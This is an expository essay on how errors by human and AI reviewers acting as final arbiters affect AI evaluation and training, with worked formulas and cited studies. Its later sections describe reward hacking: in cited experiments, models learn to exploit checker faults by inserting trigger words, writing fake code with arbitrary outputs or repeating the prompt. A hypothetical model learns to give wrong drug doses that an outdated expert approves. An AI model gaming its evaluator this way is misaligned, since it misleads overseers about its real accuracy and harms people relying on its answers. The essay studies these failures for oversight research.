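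When a model becomes very good at a test, many of its apparent mistakes can be errors in the answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Several answers first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions. Its final score was 49 out of 50, so most of its apparent mistakes were mistakes in the key. Rechecking answers that differ from the key is a good way to find such errors, but it can't find a mistake that the model and the key share.

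### Expert judgment of research

Research proposals have no answer key, and it may take months to learn which of two proposals was better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) instead used researchers' preferences as the reference labels. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety research proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

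The benchmark task is to identify which of two proposals a researcher preferred. Each label comes from a single researcher, who had to report strong confidence after the discussion and score the proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues also limited how often a proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. The table shows how often the labels matched the preferences of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion.

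| Labels | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| All labels, before discussion | 53% |
| Labels with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Final benchmark, estimated from separate scores for each proposal | 77% |
| Final benchmark, only pairs that another researcher scored in full | 83% |

The figure in the first row is close to chance. Discussion alone didn't help, as agreement afterwards was 49 per cent when cases at all levels of confidence were included. The improvement came from keeping only the cases where a researcher was still confident after talking to a colleague, and then only those with a wide gap in scores. This selection makes a better benchmark, but the 77 per cent applies to easy comparisons and would be a poor guide to how reliably one of these researchers could settle a case that everyone found difficult.

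Baig and colleagues describe the 77 per cent figure as human accuracy. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, matched 60 per cent of the labels, and the worst matched about 41 per cent. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the benchmark with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

### What a score below chance can mean

Random mistakes in the labels can't explain a score below chance. Suppose a model picks the better proposal with probability *a*, each label is right with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent. The model's expected score is:

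score = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q) = 0.5 + 2 × (a − 0.5) × (q − 0.5)

If 80 per cent of the labels are right, a model that is right 60 per cent of the time scores 56 per cent. Wrong labels pull every score towards 50 per cent, but a model that is right more than half the time still scores above 50 per cent as long as more than half the labels are right.

Luck can explain one score of 41 per cent among the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested. If the 92 pairs were independent, a model guessing at random would score more than 5 points above or below 50 per cent about a third of the time. The scores are noisier than that because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs.

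A model may also apply a consistent standard that differs from the researchers'. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 matched 69 per cent of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. Its overall score was 60 per cent, so it must have matched only about a quarter of the labels on the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same prompt. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but the models often judged by that anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, the models' scores on these pairs rose by 17 points. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but this looks like a difference in standards, and a reader who wanted the prompt answered might side with the models.

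The explanation most favourable to the model is that it was right and the researchers were wrong. If 80 per cent of the labels are right, a model that matches 41 per cent of them could be right on at most 61 per cent of pairs. To reach 61 per cent, it would have to disagree with every wrong label and about half of the right ones, which would be a strange pattern for a good judge of research. Carrying out some of the disputed proposals to see which ones worked would settle the question.

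### Disagreement, error and shared error

Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and used a language model to sort the reasons for disagreement. In 17 per cent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one did not know about relevant earlier work. The researchers who made these errors would probably accept the correction.

Another 23 per cent of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In these cases at least one researcher may well be wrong, but nobody can tell which until someone runs the experiment. In a further 21 per cent, the researchers weighted or combined importance, tractability and novelty differently, and possibly neither was wrong. A developer who counted all these disagreements as errors would overstate how often the researchers were mistaken, and would try to fix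 differences in values with more careful reading.

High agreement between reviewers can also mislead. Two reviewers for *DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark on when AI agents should ask before acting, checked 200 actions for correctness and agreed on 95.5 per cent of them. One marked 197 actions correct and 3 uncertain, while the other marked 192 correct and 8 incorrect, so they never agreed that an action was incorrect.

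Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if each reviewer gave out the same mix of verdicts at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Reviewers who mark 98.5 and 96 per cent of actions correct would agree on 0.985 × 0.96 = 94.6 per cent of them by chance. These reviewers agreed on 95.5 per cent, so kappa is (0.955 − 0.946) / (1 − 0.946) = 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They differed over how to treat actions such as safer substitutes for the expected one, and the benchmark does not use correctness as a validated measure. The same problem can arise with any final arbiter who approves nearly everything, because a second reviewer who does the same will agree with almost every verdict, including the wrong ones.

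Kappa can't detect errors that reviewers share. If two doctors learned the same outdated rule, they'll agree on every case it covers, and kappa will be high. Corrada-Emmanuel makes the same point about checking graders' answers for logical consistency, which gives no warning if all the graders accept the same wrong answer. AI judges also share errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes, because their errors were strongly correlated. Adding a human to such a panel helps only as far as the human's mistakes differ from the models'.

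### Escalated cases

So far the human has judged a fixed set of cases, but escalation sends the expert mostly hard ones. Suppose an expert gets 5 per cent of routine cases and 25 per cent of hard cases wrong. If one case in ten is hard, an audit of randomly chosen cases will find an error rate of about 7 per cent. If seven in ten escalated cases are hard, the expert will get about 19 per cent of escalated cases wrong.

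This assumes that people and models find the same cases hard, and the evidence suggests they often do. In the experiment by Jung and colleagues, annotators disagreed more often on the cases where the system abstained. Difficulty can greatly increase an AI evaluator's error rate. Gupta and Joshi cite one that rejected 0.6 per cent of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49 per cent of those to the hardest quarter.

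The reviewer of an escalated case often sees the model's answer before forming a view. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on how this affects people's judgment. In the first, 192 participants recruited through an online platform each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and then gave a final answer. The model's own answers, obtained in advance, were right on exactly three of each participant's four questions.

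The conversations raised participants' accuracy from roughly 56 to 71 per cent, still below the model's 75 per cent. Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. We can use these figures to estimate roughly how participants performed as reviewers of the model's answers.

| | Model right (576 cases) | Model wrong (192 cases) |
|---|---|---|
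| **Participant accepts the model's answer** | 82% | 62.5% |
| **Participant rejects it** | 18% | 37.5% |

Youden's J is 0.82 − 0.625, or about 0.20. Someone who accepted everything would have been right more often, 75 per cent of the time, but with a J of 0. Even 0.20 overstates the participants' skill, because in 20 of the 72 cases GPT-3.5 argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others the participants succeeded by catching the model in a contradiction or by piecing the answer together from several replies.

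Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both options. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong.

The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that these answers were usually but not always right. Half also received a checklist written by GPT-4.

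The model was right on 75 per cent of questions. Participants were right on 73 per cent with the list and 74 per cent without it. On average, the research made them more confident in the model's answer even when that answer was wrong. This also happened among the 39 participants who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues think participants grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. This is a natural mistake, because a wrong answer in law or medicine usually contains many true statements. A reviewer can confirm five of them without checking the claim that makes the answer wrong.

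Ten other people did the same research without seeing the model's answer. They also averaged 73 per cent, but their scores varied far more. The best two scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 who saw the model's answer, and the worst two scored 50 and 58. The group was small, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to it at random. Still, the results fit the idea that seeing the answer first pulls reviewers' accuracy towards the model's, which helps weak reviewers and holds back strong ones.

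None of these people were experts in the subjects, and an expert would presumably catch more. Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested. But the experiments resemble the situation where developers most need oversight, when the model knows more than the person checking it.

People also miss errors when they check an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using a web-browsing agent. In the first, participants worked with the agent to calculate what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. This is the failure rate of the person and the agent together, so it doesn't measure how often people catch the agent's errors.

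In the third study, participants judged finished work with a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident than people using the old interface. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that participants who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying the agent's process was reasonable. The study had so few participants that the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, a company that measured only review time and reviewers' confidence would have judged the new interface a success.

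### Review load

A reviewer's accuracy may also depend on how many cases they have seen that day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this for a system in which a coding agent's risky actions wait for a person's approval. Turan labelled 125 actions, mostly difficult ones, as safe, needing approval, or to be blocked.

To see how debatable these labels were, Turan had a language model label the same actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on a version of kappa for three or more raters, which is usually called moderate. The pragmatic role marked 87 actions safe and the cautious role 45. Because all three reviewers were prompts to a model, the figure indicates how much the labels depend on attitude to risk, not how much human reviewers agree.

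Turan then simulated a human reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a capacity of *C* reviews and gets worse with each further one:

reliability after ℓ reviews = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C), for ℓ above C

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, but the catch rate falls to 60 per cent by the 45th and 20 per cent from the 65th onwards. The system approves dangerous actions itself if it escalates too little, but escalating too much tires the reviewer, who then approves more of them.

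| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

As the escalation rate increases, safety rises, peaks and then falls. This result comes from a model, with no human participants, and Turan says it follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The formula also leaves out rest, so a break wouldn't make a simulated reviewer any less tired. The percentages shouldn't guide staffing decisions. But if real reviewers tire in anything like this way, each change to the escalation threshold would change the expert's error rate, so a developer couldn't measure that rate once and then treat it as fixed.

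### Arbitration in breast screening

In medicine, the results of tiered review can be checked against something closer to a true answer. In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammogram. If they disagree about whether to recall her for further tests, a third reader or a group usually arbitrates. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, 2018) covers one year's results for 805,206 women at 33 centres.

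For 49,857 of the women, at least one reader wanted a recall. After arbitration, the centres recalled 32,863. Further tests found cancer in 7,055 women, and in 627 of these cases only the second reader had flagged the mammogram. The first readers, who were trained experts, had therefore missed at least 8.9 per cent of the cancers that screening found, an error rate measured against a diagnosis instead of a colleague's opinion.

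The arbiters' own error rate is harder to find. About 21 per cent of the women finally recalled had cancer. The other recalls should not be counted as mistakes, because a one-in-five chance of cancer is a good reason for further tests. The errors that matter most are among the roughly 17,000 women whom one reader had flagged but who were not recalled. They had no further tests at the time, so any cancer the arbiters missed would be found only through symptoms or a later screening. To count these cases, researchers have to follow the women for years and match their screening records with later diagnoses.

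In AI oversight, wrongly rejected cases usually leave no evidence of the mistake. When a reviewer rejects a sound program, nobody runs it, so the error goes unrecorded, whereas a faulty program that the reviewer approves may crash in use and expose the error.

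## What random errors at the top do to a trained model

A model trained on final verdicts learns from the wrong ones as well as the right ones. Random errors do less harm than errors that follow a pattern, because they shrink the apparent difference between good and bad outputs without reversing it. For preference labels, a few lines of algebra give the size of this effect.

### Flipped preference labels

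A reward model usually assumes that the probability *p* of people preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores:

gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose careful judges would prefer A 90 per cent of the time. The gap is then ln 9, or 2.20. Now suppose the final arbiter records the opposite of the careful judgment on a random share *e* of comparisons. A label can favour A in two ways: the careful judgment favoured A and the arbiter recorded it correctly, or the judgment favoured B and the arbiter flipped it. So:

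P(label favours A) = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

With *e* at 0.2, the probability that a label favors A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A reward model trained as if the labels were correct learns a gap of ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05. It still ranks A above B, but by less than half the true gap.

| True preference for A | True gap | Labels that favour A | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
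| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

Random label errors shrink the learned gap between responses most where the preference is clearest. If a fifth of the labels are flipped, no response can win more than 80 per cent of its comparisons, so the learned gap can't exceed ln 4, or 1.39. A reply that nearly everyone would reject then scores only slightly lower than one that nine people in ten would reject.

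Rearranging the formula shows why the order survives:

P(label favours A) − 0.5 = (1 − 2e) × (p − 0.5)

For any flip rate *e* below one half, the label probability stays on the same side of 0.5 as the true preference but moves closer to 0.5, so the preference takes more labels to detect. For closely matched responses, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e)². That factor is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20 per cent, 6.3 at 30 per cent, 25 at 40 per cent and 100 at 45 per cent. Cutting an arbiter's flip rate from 20 to 10 per cent lowers the factor from 2.8 to 1.6, so the less accurate arbiter needs about 1.8 times as many labels for the same result.

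The smaller reward gap also affects the policy. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The best policy under this rule multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward / β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. If β is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, the trained model gives A 90 per cent of the time with clean labels and 74 per cent with the noisy ones. Lowering β to 0.48 would restore the 90 per cent for this pair, but other pairs would need a different β, and a developer who took the labels as true would see no reason to change β at all.

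Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured this effect in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They used a large reward model as a simulated perfect arbiter and flipped a chosen share of its preferences. They then trained a small model, with 770 million parameters, directly on the altered preferences for summaries and for assistant replies, and used the original reward model to measure how often the trained model beat its starting point.

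Below 30 per cent noise, each further 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The label-count formula would suggest this pattern. At 45 per cent noise the trained model still won more than half the time, but at 50 per cent it did worse than the model it started from. Gao and colleagues also tried making noise more likely on closely matched pairs, and found no significant difference at the same overall rate. Strengthening the KL penalty did not help and sometimes lowered the win rate further.

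### Why the sign of J matters

A common method of reinforcement learning with a verifier, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with one another. Each answer's reward becomes a group-normalised advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The accepted answers each get an advantage of +1.73 and the rejected ones −0.58. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

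*Rate or Fate?* works out what happens when the verifier makes random errors. Let *p* now be the probability that the model answers a given question wrongly, and let TPR and FPR be the verifier's true-positive and false-positive rates. The average reward is:

q = TPR × (1 − p) + FPR × p

Rewards are all 0 or 1, so their standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). The average advantage is (TPR − q) / σ for a right answer and (FPR − q) / σ for a wrong one. The first exceeds the second by (TPR − FPR) / σ, where the numerator is Youden's J.

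Training changes *p* in proportion to this difference. Two further factors of p(1 − p) slow the change when *p* is near 0 or 1. One arises because a group needs both right and wrong answers for a comparison, and the other because a probability near its limit moves little for a given change in the model's internal scores. With η as the learning rate:

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

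Everything on the right side of the equation except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of training. Wrong answers become rarer if J is positive and more common if it is negative. If J is 0, training pushes the model toward neither right nor wrong answers. When false positives and false negatives are equally common, at rate *e*, J equals 1 − 2e, the same factor that shrank the preference labels.

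A reviewer with the same error rates as the hypothetical evaluator described earlier rejects 10 per cent of right answers and accepts 20 per cent of wrong ones, so J is 0.70. On a question the model gets wrong half the time, J / σ is 1.41 with this reviewer and 2.00 with a perfect verifier, so the model learns at 70 per cent of the speed it would with a perfect verifier.

The slowdown is worse on questions the model has nearly mastered. When *p* is 0.01, J / σ is 2.26 with this reviewer and 10.05 with a perfect one, so the model learns at less than a quarter of the speed. With a perfect reviewer, the rare wrong answer stands out because it is the only one rejected in its group. This reviewer also rejects a tenth of the right answers, so most of its rejections at that stage are mistakes.

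This weakens the paper's rule of thumb that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training time. By the paper's own formula, the remaining error after training time *t* eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if the verifier never rejects a right answer, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. In the second case, cutting the remaining error to a hundredth takes 100 times as long, rather than 10 times. On a fixed budget, a model trained with a verifier that sometimes rejects right answers may therefore never match one trained with a verifier that doesn't.

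### The experiment on Python tasks

*Rate or Fate?* tests the formula on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, using 10,239 Python problems with unit tests. The researchers flipped the tests' verdicts at chosen rates, trained the model for two passes through the data, and evaluated it on 594 other problems with unflipped verdicts. They ran each setting five times and used no KL penalty. The untrained model solved 12.8 per cent of the problems on the first attempt.

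| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved | Share of the clean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | 73% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | 23% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | 8% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | Below the starting point |

The second row has the same error rates as the reviewer above. Training with those errors lowered final accuracy by 2.2 points but kept 73 per cent of the gain, close to the J of 0.7. Two passes are too few to show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

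The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ because J isn't the only term in the formula. The paper links the difference to the long-run rates of 1/t and 1/t², but those rates predict that the verifier with no false negatives should do better, and it did worse. The early stage of training explains the difference better. The untrained model was wrong about 87 per cent of the time. On a question of that difficulty, σ is about 0.19 for the verifier that makes only false negatives and 0.44 for the one that makes only false positives. Dividing the same J by a smaller σ gives a stronger signal. On hard questions, a final arbiter who is too strict should therefore do less harm than one who is too lenient with the same J.

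### Evidence that models tolerate noise

Other experiments have found much smaller losses. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems. For a random share of the questions, they flipped the rewards, so that every wrong answer earned a reward and every right one earned nothing. With 40 per cent of questions flipped, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from about 5 per cent to a peak of 72.02 per cent, compared with 75.85 per cent for clean training. With half the questions flipped, where J is 0, training collapsed.

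Part of the reason may be that the model needed little information from the verdicts. In a second experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored correctness and rewarded the model for phrases such as "First I need to". Its score peaked at 70.21 per cent, then fell because its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space before answering. They conclude that Qwen had already learned to reason before this training, and that the rewards mainly drew out that ability. If so, the 72 per cent result is weak evidence that noisy verdicts could teach a model something new.

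They also tried reward models with natural errors on open-ended questions. In head-to-head comparisons, the policy trained with a reward model that agreed with 85 per cent of human preferences had a net advantage of only 4 points over the policy trained with a 75 per cent model, but 25 points over the one trained with a 65 per cent model. The weakest reward model also gave scores bunched around the middle of its scale, so its error rate may not explain the whole gap.

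In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. With a chosen probability, they reversed all the test results for a whole group of attempts at a problem. The table shows the average score (roughly the share of tests passed) on 90 other problems late in training. The untrained model scored 48.7 per cent.

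| Groups flipped | J | Late score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 89.0% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 88.4% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 88.4% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 87.0% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 80.6% |
| 50% | 0.0 | 35.5% |

The loss at 20 per cent noise is only 0.6 points, but with four runs per setting, the 95 per cent interval extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The pattern across noise levels is clearer than any single figure, with little loss up to 30 per cent noise and a steep loss from 40 per cent.

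Reversing a whole group is a mild error. It negates every advantage in the group, so at an error rate of *e*, a group with advantages A contributes (1 − *e*)A − *e*A, or (1 − 2*e*)A, on average. The direction is right whenever *e* is below one half. Errors on individual attempts instead scramble the ranking within a group. At a 10 per cent error rate, the best score was 89.1 per cent with whole groups flipped, 86.4 per cent with individual attempts flipped and 85.4 per cent with individual test results flipped, compared with 90.0 per cent for clean training. The 86.4 and 85.4 per cent figures come from only two runs each, but they are evidence against the view of Lv and colleagues that flipping individual outputs has little effect on final performance. A human reviewer is also more likely to misjudge individual outputs than everything the model writes about one question.

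Two features of the experiment made the noise less harmful than a real arbiter's errors would be. Plesner and colleagues kept a penalty for answers without a code block and never flipped it. Early in training, the model often ran out of space before finishing an answer, so some of its improvement came from learning to finish, which the noise didn't affect.

They also redrew the flips each time a problem came up. The model worked through 260 batches of 48 problems, so it met each problem about 33 times. At 30 per cent noise, only about one problem in a hundred would be flipped on most of those passes, and at 40 per cent, about one in eight. A final arbiter usually judges a case once and the verdict stays in the dataset, so an error would recur on all 33 passes. Even if the arbiter's errors are random across cases, repetition can't average them out within a case. For stored labels, the two-pass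 experiment on Python tasks is probably the better guide, although there too the verifier judged new answers each time.

### Where the tolerance runs out

The same noise can ruin a different model. When Lv and colleagues repeated their maths experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero with 30 per cent of questions flipped. J was still 0.4, so the formula predicts only slower learning. Llama had also done much worse than Qwen with clean rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports more broadly that models tolerate unreliable rewards on tasks they already handle well but fail to improve on tasks they don't.

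Tolerance for noise depends on both the model and the task. On the short Python problems, Llama-3.1-8B's best score was 65.1 per cent with 10 per cent of groups flipped and 65.8 per cent without noise. Its later scores fell well below the peak in both cases, so noise was not its main problem there.

The KL penalty sets another limit. The training runs in *Rate or Fate?* and those by Lv and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues all left it out, yet many developers use one. Without it, the formula drives *p* towards 0 for any positive J, however slowly. With it, training stops where the pull of the reward balances the pull back to the starting model:

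β × (starting log-odds − final log-odds) = η × C × (J / σ) × p(1 − p)

If p is the probability of a wrong answer, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). C depends on how the model spreads its probability over different ways of being right and wrong. A lower J weakens the right-hand side, so the model ends up closer to where it started.

Suppose a model initially gets a question wrong half the time, and its developers choose a penalty that would let it settle at 7 per cent wrong with a perfect verifier. With the reviewer whose J is 0.7, it settles at about 12 per cent, and further training makes no difference. Halving the penalty would bring it back to about 7 per cent. But developers use the penalty to keep the model from drifting into odd behaviour that happens to score well, and they need some idea of how often the reviewer is wrong to weaken it safely.

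Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by El Mansouri and colleagues in which randomly flipping individual verdicts lowered results by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. The experiment used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes, but not clipping, a common limit on how far one update can change an answer's probability. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy result by about 6 points, so noise alone may not account for the whole loss.

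### The dispute over random rewards

One set of results seems to contradict the formula, which implies that a model should learn nothing from random rewards because their J is 0. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. The Llama and OLMo model families improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on a newer set of competition problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) likewise notes that methods using noisy or random rewards have not carried over to those two families.

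Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that clipping favours answers to which the model already gives high probability, and Qwen's tendency to reason in code happens to work well. Another is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reproduce the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama. *Mirage or Method?* argues instead that the effect depends on how well the model already fits the task, since random rewards also helped on some tasks where contamination did not seem to be the reason.

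Whichever is right, a rising score on an old benchmark doesn't show that the verdicts were informative. The 72 per cent result comes from a related Qwen model on the same benchmark, so it may overstate how much noise a model can tolerate when it has to learn from the verdicts.

Training data can also contain fewer errors than reported. A blog post from the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) describes work that re-examined a claim that training on entirely wrong answers lowered performance by only about 5 per cent. Many of the "wrong" answers turned out to be right. With a more carefully built set of wrong answers, performance fell by over 9 per cent.

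### The cost of ignoring random errors

In the experiments with deliberately flipped verdicts, researchers could still score the trained model against a trusted standard. A developer who relies on a fallible final arbiter usually has to score the model with that same arbiter. With the reviewer above, a model that improves from 50 to 80 per cent correct appears to improve from 55 to 76 per cent, and a perfect model scores 90 per cent. The developer sees less progress than the model has made, and might stop training too early.

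If an arbiter's errors really were random, treating it as infallible would mostly slow training and lower final accuracy somewhat. For a capable model and an arbiter with a J around 0.7, the experiments suggest a final loss of a few points, though a weaker model or a strong KL penalty could make it much larger. More labels and longer training would recover part of that loss, and the developer could add both without knowing which verdicts were wrong. This doesn't hold for errors that a model can learn to trigger, because further training gives the model more chances to find them.

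## What systematic errors at the top do to a trained model

An arbiter's average error rate can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a medical expert misjudges 15 per cent of a model's answers, and is equally likely to misjudge right and wrong ones. If the mistakes are random, J is 0.70 and training improves the model on every kind of question. But the expert could have the same error rate if most of the mistakes concerned one drug, whose recommended dose has changed since the expert qualified.

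| Questions | Share of cases | Expert's error rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the drug | 10% | 78% | −0.56 |
| All others | 90% | 8% | 0.84 |
| Overall | 100% | 15% | 0.70 |

On the drug questions, a wrong answer earns a reward 78 per cent of the time and a right one only 22 per cent. Because the sign of J sets the direction of training, the model gets worse at these questions while it improves on the rest. With enough training and no KL penalty, it would end up wrong on every drug question and right on all the others. The expert would then approve 90.6 per cent of its answers but only 85 per cent of a perfect model's, so a developer who chose between the two models by approval rate would pick the one that gives the wrong doses.

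This reversal happens only if the model can tell the drug questions from the others, which a capable model could easily do. If it had to treat all questions alike, its training would depend on the average J of 0.70.

A model can choose what to put in its answers, though not which questions it is asked. Suppose an arbiter judges perfectly, except that it accepts every answer written in a certain style. If 5 per cent of the model's wrong answers have that style before training, the false-positive rate is 5 per cent and J is 0.95. If training then spreads the style to every answer, the false-positive rate rises to 100 per cent and J falls to 0, although the arbiter hasn't changed.

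### Delay, plateau and collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by building faults into a perfect checker. The models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Since a program can compute the right answer, the researchers could compare the reward a model earned with the reward a perfect checker would have given.

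They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Training ran for up to 500 steps, and at each step the model gave four answers to each of 64 new questions. Both models began with about 20 per cent accuracy and reached about 90 per cent when trained with a correct checker. The table shows their accuracy on 500 further questions after training.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Usual outcome |
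|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal training |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common maths format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
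| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, the model learns more slowly but ends up about as accurate as it would have with a correct checker. In a plateau, it improves and then gets stuck. In a collapse, its true accuracy falls.

A plateau can arise when the checker accepts nearly every answer, as the one that accepted near misses did by about step 50. When all four answers to a question earn a reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. Some of the gain before a plateau may not be learning, because the untrained Qwen model scored 20.6 per cent with the random sampling used in training but 53.3 per cent with less random sampling.

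The two trigger words had different effects because the models learned different habits from them. With "Certainly", they mostly put the word at the start and reasoned correctly. With "python", they wrote what looked like a program and then gave an arbitrary number as its output. For the sum above, one answer was −33.054, when the right answer is 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues took a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer and restricted it to those above or those below. The restricted checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models trained with it ended up worse, especially OLMo, probably because the reward now pushed them towards answers that were consistently too high or too low.

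A fault that ruins one model can also have no effect on another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the fault involving that word did not affect it. But it collapsed with most versions of the checker that accepted near misses. A larger model, OLMo3-32B, showed the same broad pattern as the two main models.

### Which errors a model learns to exploit

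To explain these outcomes, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They work out the advantage each answer would have had with a correct checker, written A\*, and average it over the answers that contain the trigger:

C(trigger) = average of A\* over answers containing the trigger

Suppose two of four answers to a question are right. With a correct checker, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. A phrase's conditional advantage is the average advantage of the answers that contain it. If a phrase appears in both right answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. If it appears only in a wrong answer, its conditional advantage is −1.

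They then took short phrases that appeared in 5 to 15 per cent of the untrained OLMo model's answers, and trained a separate copy of the model with each phrase as the trigger. Four of the results show the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
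| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases associated with good answers led to plateaus, however common they were. Those associated with bad answers caused a collapse if they were common, but tended to die out if they were rare. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and the model learned to solve the problems before the phrase could spread.

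Each phrase had only one training run, so the exact boundary between common and rare is uncertain. A developer can count how often a phrase occurs, but needs the right answers to calculate its conditional advantage. If the faulty arbiter is the developer's only source of answers, the developer can't use conditional advantage to predict the damage.

These triggers worked every time, whereas a human reviewer might fall for the same trick only sometimes. When "python" worked 80 per cent of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50 per cent, the model stopped exploiting the word and did almost as well as when trained with a correct checker. This is probably because right answers were always rewarded, so once the model could solve more than half of the problems, honest work earned more reward than the trick. On a task where honest attempts succeed only 10 per cent of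 the time, a trick that works half the time would still earn more.

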